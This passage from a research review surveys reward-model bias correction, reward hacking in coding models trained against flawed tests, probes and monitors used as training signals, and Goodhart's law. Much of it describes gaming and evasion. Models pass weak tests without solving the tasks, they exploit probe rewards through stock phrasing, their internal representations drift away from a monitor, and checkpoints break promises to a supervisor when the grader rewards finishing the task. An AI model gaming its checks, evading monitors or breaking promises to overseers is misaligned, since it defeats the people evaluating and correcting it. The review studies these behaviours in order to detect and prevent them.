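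Three linear networks use these variables. The reward head computes the score from $z_c$ alone. The decoder reconstructs $h$ from both parts. The *adversary* tries to predict the annotators' choices from $z_n$. During training, the adversary gets better at this, while a *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of its gradient on the way back to the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. The objective is

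$$\min_{\text{all other parts}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c K_c + \lambda_n K_n + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward head, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the same loss for the adversary. $K_c$ and $K_n$ penalise each part for departing from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information that part carries. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared reconstruction error.

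Yang and colleagues trained reward models on mathematics and dialogue, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier methods: GoalRM, which adds a contrastive objective, and InfoRM, which limits the information in a single set of variables. They then used each reward model to train a language model. "Familiar" benchmarks come from the same source as the training data.

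| Result (%) | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, mathematics, familiar | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Right choice, mathematics, other | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Right choice, dialogue, familiar | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Right choice, dialogue, other | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Trained model's mathematics, familiar | 67.8 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
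| Trained model's mathematics, other | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

CausalRM has the best averages, usually by one to three points over the next best method. InfoRM's scores collapsed in the last two rows partly because the model trained with it often left out the final answer that the format required. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM-trained model to the one trained with the standard reward model in 55% of familiar comparisons, preferred the standard one in 12%, and rated the rest as ties.

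We can learn little about shortcuts from these averages. Every method did better on the unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks than on the familiar ones, so the unfamiliar ones are probably easier. Also, no known shortcut reverses in them. Three further tests are more informative.

Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics answers by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods that explicitly target length. Removing the adversary from CausalRM raised it to 0.13. All the answers in this test are correct, so keeping the average score constant across lengths is a fair goal, though it might not be for open-ended questions.

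To test flattery, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, and to 30% of both in the test data. This lowered the standard reward model's accuracy on familiar dialogue by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. However, the phrase is a fixed opening that expresses no agreement with anyone's opinion. The test therefore doesn't measure the agreement that Fein and colleagues found hard to remove, which depends on what the user has said and what the answer claims.

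The third test checks whether the score responds to correctness, its target. The researchers changed only the final answer in mathematics solutions. When they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model and 29.1% for InfoRM. The reverse edit gave almost the same percentages. Of the three tests, this one gives the best evidence that the score follows correctness, because it holds length and style nearly fixed.

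### Why the objective doesn't explain the results

CausalRM's objective does not identify which features are spurious. A spurious feature predicts the annotators' choices in the training data, so the adversary removes it from $z_n$ along with everything else that predicts those choices. The only other place the encoder can put it is $z_c$.

In the two-feature example, let $Y$ be the quality that annotators prefer. The feature $h_2$ is less noisy than $h_1$ but unstable. The encoder can store $h_1 + 4h_2$ in $z_c$ and $h_1 - h_2$ in $z_n$. Then $z_c$ contains all the information about $Y$. During training, $Y$ cancels out of $z_n$, so the adversary can't predict $Y$ from it. Together, $z_c$ and $z_n$ reconstruct both features exactly. This solution satisfies the objective, but the reward is still the ordinary predictor, which fails when the sign of $h_2$'s relation to $Y$ reverses.

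Yang and colleagues do provide an identifiability theorem, but it describes a different situation. The theorem assumes that:

- the data come from several environments, which differ only in the spurious variables
- those environments vary enough to reveal any dependence on the spurious variables
- the learned $z_c$ has the same distribution in every environment
- the true reward-relevant variables contain everything needed to predict the reward and nothing more, and the learned $z_c$ is also sufficient for predicting it.

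CausalRM trains on one pooled dataset without environment labels, and no term in its objective compares environments. The third condition is therefore an assumption about the trained model that training does nothing to bring about. The second condition is the same as in the first theorem of Ng and colleagues, so no finite number of environments can satisfy it when the variables are continuous.

The theorem also defines the spurious variables as those that don't affect the reward once the relevant ones are known. If annotators' choices define the reward and annotators prefer longer responses, length counts as relevant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causal mechanisms from preference data alone is still an open problem, and suggest that future work use proxies or several controlled environments.

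The experimental gains are still real, and the ablations suggest where they come from. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics by 4.1 points, and removing both limits on information lowered it by 11.0. The penalties may favour features that are simple to encode or consistent across many prompts, which could happen to exclude the shortcuts tested. Without a mechanism that distinguishes shortcuts from quality, there is no reason to expect the same result for every shortcut.

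### Checking the score after optimisation

All these methods are also hard to evaluate. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, but training a language model against it produces new ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same, and changing only the starting language model is enough to produce all of these outcomes.

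Such a shift can happen because spurious features are correlated with one another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a reward model that penalises length could reward flattery.

They also trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model that penalized length. At the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Flattery did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused the change. The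 loss of accuracy may come partly from the shorter answers, since the experiment doesn't separate the effects of brevity and overconfidence.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show the correction had worked. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results as well as correctness. Ng and colleagues tested only the reward models. Yang and colleagues trained language models against theirs, which is the right kind of test, but accuracy and win rates alone wouldn't reveal whether one bias had replaced another.

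## Coding models trained against a flawed test suite

After optimisation, a model's programs are easier to check than a chatbot's answers, because thorough tests come close to settling whether a program works. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) therefore trained language models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses to supply the reward. They measured the true result with a complete set that was not used in training.

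They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes programs and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each program's reward was the share of the incomplete tests it passed. A program counts as a *hack* if it passes at least 80% of the incomplete tests but under 10% of the complete ones.

The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. Rewarding the model for passing them was useful until around step 100, when the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49. Further training was harmful, as the pass rate on the complete tests fell to 0.12 while the share of hacks climbed to about 0.65.

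### Three signals and their directions

Beigi and colleagues wanted to know what the model learns before the hacks become common. They looked for three abilities: assessing whether a program solves the task, predicting what the incomplete tests will accept, and explaining how a program could pass them without solving the task. To find a direction for each ability, they proceeded as follows:

1. Assemble a fixed set of problems with finished programs, including honest solutions, hacks and ordinary failures.
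2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), ask the model one question per ability about each program.
3. Record the representation at the last token of the question, before the model answers.
4. Have two other language models score each answer from 0 to 5.
5. At step 200, average the representations that preceded answers scoring 4 or 5, and subtract the average for answers scoring 0 or 1. The difference is the direction $v_k$ for ability $k$.
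6. Freeze $v_k$ and apply it to every checkpoint.

If $h_i(t)$ is the representation for program $i$ at step $t$, the tracked signal is the average position along the direction:

$$S_k(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_k \cdot h_i(t)}{\|v_k\|}.$$

On held-out examples, the directions predicted high-scoring answers with AUROCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85. The three signals appeared one after another, all before sustained hacking began. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations.

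| Event | Step, from the direction | Step, from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of correctness appears | 22 | 27 |
| Prediction of what the tests accept appears | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about the gap appears | 96 | 103 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 | 164 |

The change appears in the directions four to seven steps before it appears in the answers. This is weak evidence that the representation comes first, because the two measures have different scales and the exact step depends on the chosen threshold.

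### Forecasting the hacks

To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues used the answers rather than the directions. Their joint score is the share of the fixed hacks for which all three answers score at least 4. It passed 0.35 at step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. They also sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by joint score and current hack rate, then checked the hack rate 20 steps later.

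| Current hack rate | Later rate, low joint score | Later rate, medium | Later rate, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5 to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15 to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacks but has a high joint score is therefore more likely to hack soon than one that already hacks fairly often but has a low score. But the table controls for the current hack rate and not for the training step. The joint score rises during training, so the checkpoints that rarely hack but have high scores are probably later ones, which are closer to the onset of hacking. Comparing different runs at the same step would show whether the score improves predictions based on training time alone.

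Comparisons between models give some support. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a joint score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 0.78 and 65% for the main model. But an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest joint score, 0.82, and hacked 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

### Removing the directions and changing the tests

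Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions computed from shuffled labels. Ordinary coding accuracy, measured without any mention of an evaluator, fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. So the model uses something in these directions. But removing them didn't make the model honest. It also suppressed programs that passed the incomplete tests and some of the complete ones, and ordinary failures became more common.

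Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at step 180, when its hack rate was about 40%, and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they repaired two of the three weaknesses, 85% to 91% of the remaining hacks used the third. The model's explanations of that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before hacks using it increased.

With the complete tests as the reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the joint score stayed near 0.73. After 80 such steps, restoring the flawed tests brought back sustained hacking in 22 steps instead of the original 164. The joint score therefore tracks the model's ability to hack rather than its current behavior. A monitor based on this score would flag a model that had almost stopped hacking, which is reasonable if the flawed tests might return and misleading otherwise.

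Only a random reward lowered the joint score, from 0.74 to about 0.15. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability survives under any coherent reward. Random rewards might have made the model's answers worse in general, which would also lower the score.

### What the correctness direction follows

The labels for these directions come from judges who read the model's answers but don't see any test results. The judges are instructed to give the top mark for correctness assessment to a clear verdict with concrete reasons, and they aren't told to check whether the verdict is right. A confident but mistaken explanation of why a hack solves the task could score 5, as could an accurate explanation of why it fails. So the "correctness" direction separates programs on which the model takes a clear position from those on which it is vague.

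The paper reports that at step 40, after the correctness signal had appeared, the model treated 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning and acknowledged failure in only 11%. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%. The signal therefore appeared while the model was still wrong about most hacks, and the score isn't designed to measure the later improvement in the model's judgement.

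A better test of whether the direction responds to correctness would be to break a working program with a small edit and see whether the projection changes. Beigi and colleagues could also compute a direction from the complete test results they already have for the fixed programs. Removing their control direction for coding success lowered ordinary coding accuracy from 0.61 to 0.44. Removing the other three directions together hardly affected accuracy, so much of what the model needs to write working programs seems to lie outside those three directions.

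The joint score has a firmer basis, because a high mark for reasoning about the gap requires describing a specific way the program could pass the tests and fail the task. Such a way exists for the fixed hacks. But the question itself raises the possibility that the tests don't match the task. This may partly explain why about a third of the mechanisms the model named when asked were missing from its reasoning while it worked.

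### Whether a frozen direction keeps its meaning

Applying a direction from step 200 to step 20 assumes that the direction represents the same thing at both steps. A low reading at step 20 could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it stores the relevant information along another direction.

A rise in $S_k(t)$ is also ambiguous, because $S_k(t)$ is an average over all the programs. Suppose half the programs have clear verdicts and lie at 3 along the direction, while the other half lie at 1, so the average is 2. If training shifts every representation by 2 along the direction, the average rises to 4, but the two groups are no further apart. Fitting a new direction at each checkpoint and checking how well it separates the programs there would distinguish a general shift from a real gain.

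A frozen direction can keep tracking its target through a fair amount of training. In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a correctness probe on a small language model before reinforcement learning and tested it afterwards. Its AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a probe trained on the later model. The reward came from a program that checks answers exactly, so this training put no direct pressure on the probe, unlike the training in the project's next experiment.

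### A correctness probe as the reward

In this project, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, a right answer is 97 − 46 + 11. Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the exact checker with the probe's estimate that the answer was right, and trained the model for 100 steps from two starting points.

| Starting model | Probe's estimate | Checker's score during training | Accuracy of first answer on held-out problems |
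|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained with the checker | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.55 → 0.24 |
| Not yet trained with the checker | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 0.29 → 0.07 |

The paper reports losses of 25 and 22 percentage points, but these figures come from different columns. The losses are 25 and 13 points on the checker's score, and 31 and 22 points on held-out problems. On both measures, using the probe as a reward lowered performance, even though the probe had been almost perfect at recognising right answers.

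The model had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as announcements of step-by-step reasoning. Before this training, 15% of answers contained at least three kinds, and the number of kinds in an answer had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. In the run that started from the less trained model, every answer contained at least three, and the correlation fell to 0.03. One such answer gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, when the target was 25.

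Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the model uses the probe's direction by steering along it at the end of the reasoning, with a random direction as the control. Before the probe was used as the reward, accuracy differed from the control by −7, +2 and −3 points at three steering strengths. Afterwards, the differences were +4, +8 and −5 points. They conclude that optimisation gave the direction a causal effect it did not have before.

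This is weak evidence. Each test used about 97 partly written answers, so a difference of 8 points could be due to chance. At that strength, accuracy was 25% with the probe's direction, 24% with no steering and 17% with the random direction, so the gap arises mostly because the random direction lowered accuracy. The idea that optimising a direction can turn it into one the model uses is still interesting, but it needs a larger test.

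The same probe worked well when no model was trained against it. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried multiplying the probe's estimate by the checker's score, which caps the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1, and using the probe to choose which answers to train on. Neither method led to a collapse. Both still relied on the checker, though, and people are most tempted to use a probe as a reward when they have no checker.

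### Stronger evidence on probes in training

The best case for using probes as rewards comes from Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct false claims in its own answers. A larger model labelled examples using web search, and the team trained probes to reproduce its judgements at about a hundredth of the cost. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

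The full system, which also used probes to find suspect claims and pick the best of 32 attempted corrections for each, reduced hallucinations by 58%. The trained model alone accounted for only 10 of those points. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The trained model achieved its 10-point reduction without making fewer factual claims.

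Prasad and colleagues' probes read the answers through a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could change its text but not how the copy represented that text. After training, the probes chose corrections equally well from the new model's own representations, which suggests that the relevant directions had not moved. Yeung and Ramaswamy instead updated their probe's copy to the latest checkpoint each round. Keeping the copy frozen might not have prevented their model from exploiting the probe, since it did so mainly through its wording. The two studies also differ in their tasks, model sizes and other parts of the reward, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of their different results. Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that more optimisation would defeat their probes.

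In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with loopholes and penalised it whenever a probe flagged an answer as a hack. On coding tasks, the model first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Later its representations also shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have on the original model. The penalty alone caused this shift, although no gradient passed through the probe.

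Dropping the flagged answers from training prevented the shift. A penalty rewards lower probe readings, whereas a dropped answer produces no update. Hacks the probe missed still spread because training continued to reward them. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a similar filter for reasoning written for show, with the probe applied to a frozen base model.

Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training. Simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made random errors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, since random errors leave no pattern for the model to exploit. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) recommends detectors that catch over 90% of lies, strong regularisation towards a trusted model, and a separate monitor,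 kept out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

### Siding with the grader

In these experiments, researchers look for signals about the evaluator inside the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead change what the model believes about its evaluator and observe its behaviour. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that exploits a weak test out of habit need not be reward-seeking.

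They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$, such as a particular way of building lists in Python, and the developers $D$ prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use the feature:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ prefers } f,\ D \text{ prefers not-}f) - \text{rate}_f(G \text{ prefers not-}f,\ D \text{ prefers } f).$$

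A positive gap means the model favors the grader. Telling the model only about the grader would be less informative, because the model might infer that the developers also want what the grader accepts.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task.

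| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint might simply absorb the documents better, but gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed fairly flat during training in the coding evaluations, which makes this less likely. In a separate check, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models had learned to please. The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run, and the promise test compares only two of its checkpoints.

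This experiment shows use but does not locate a subspace. The closest link to an internal signal is in Anthropic's work, which Højmark and colleagues describe. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder to exploit, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

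### When optimising a proxy does harm

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law studies when increasing a proxy stops helping the target. The proxy can be written as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare, determines whether further optimisation is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form).

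Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show why the tail of the error distribution matters. Suppose the value $V$ is standard normal, the error $X$ is independent of it, and we keep only cases with $U \ge 10$. If $X$ is also standard normal, value and error contribute equally, and the average $V$ among the kept cases is about 5.1. If $X$ instead exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, nearly all the kept cases pass because of a large error, and their average $V$ is only about 0.2. Stricter selection then doesn't help, since raising the threshold to 100 lowers the average to about 0.02.

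Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model, measured by the *KL divergence* between the two models' output distributions. With heavy-tailed rewards, this penalty doesn't guarantee protection. A model that gets a reward of a million on one answer in 100,000 gains 10 points on average. If rewards have the $1/x^2$ tail, the original model produces such answers about once in a trillion, and the KL divergence between the two models is below 0.001. With a normal tail, it would be about five million. Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models and found the rewards consistent with light tails.

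Heavy tails can't explain the coding run, because both of its pass rates lie between 0 and 1 and the error is therefore bounded. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorems don't cover it either. They require the error to be independent of the value and the value to have no upper limit. Among programs that pass all the incomplete tests, $U = 1$ and so

$$X = 1 - V.$$

The error is largest for the programs with the least value. Perfect and worthless programs in this group get the same reward, so training favours whichever kind the model can produce more reliably. For example, it favours hacks if they score 1 every time and honest attempts average 0.6.

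Coupling between value and error doesn't always reverse the effect of optimisation. If $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, and covariance $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2 + 2c}\; u.$$

If the value has variance 1 and the proxy's error has variance 4, a proxy of 10 implies an expected value of 2 when value and error are independent, and about 0.6 when their correlation is −0.4. The negative correlation weakens the relation between proxy and value but doesn't change its sign, however large $u$ becomes. In the coding run the sign changed around step 100, so the coupling itself must have changed as the model moved from solving problems to acting on the tests directly, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

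*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate such a breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the error, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. Beigi and colleagues could see the breaking point as it happened because they had kept the complete tests out of training.
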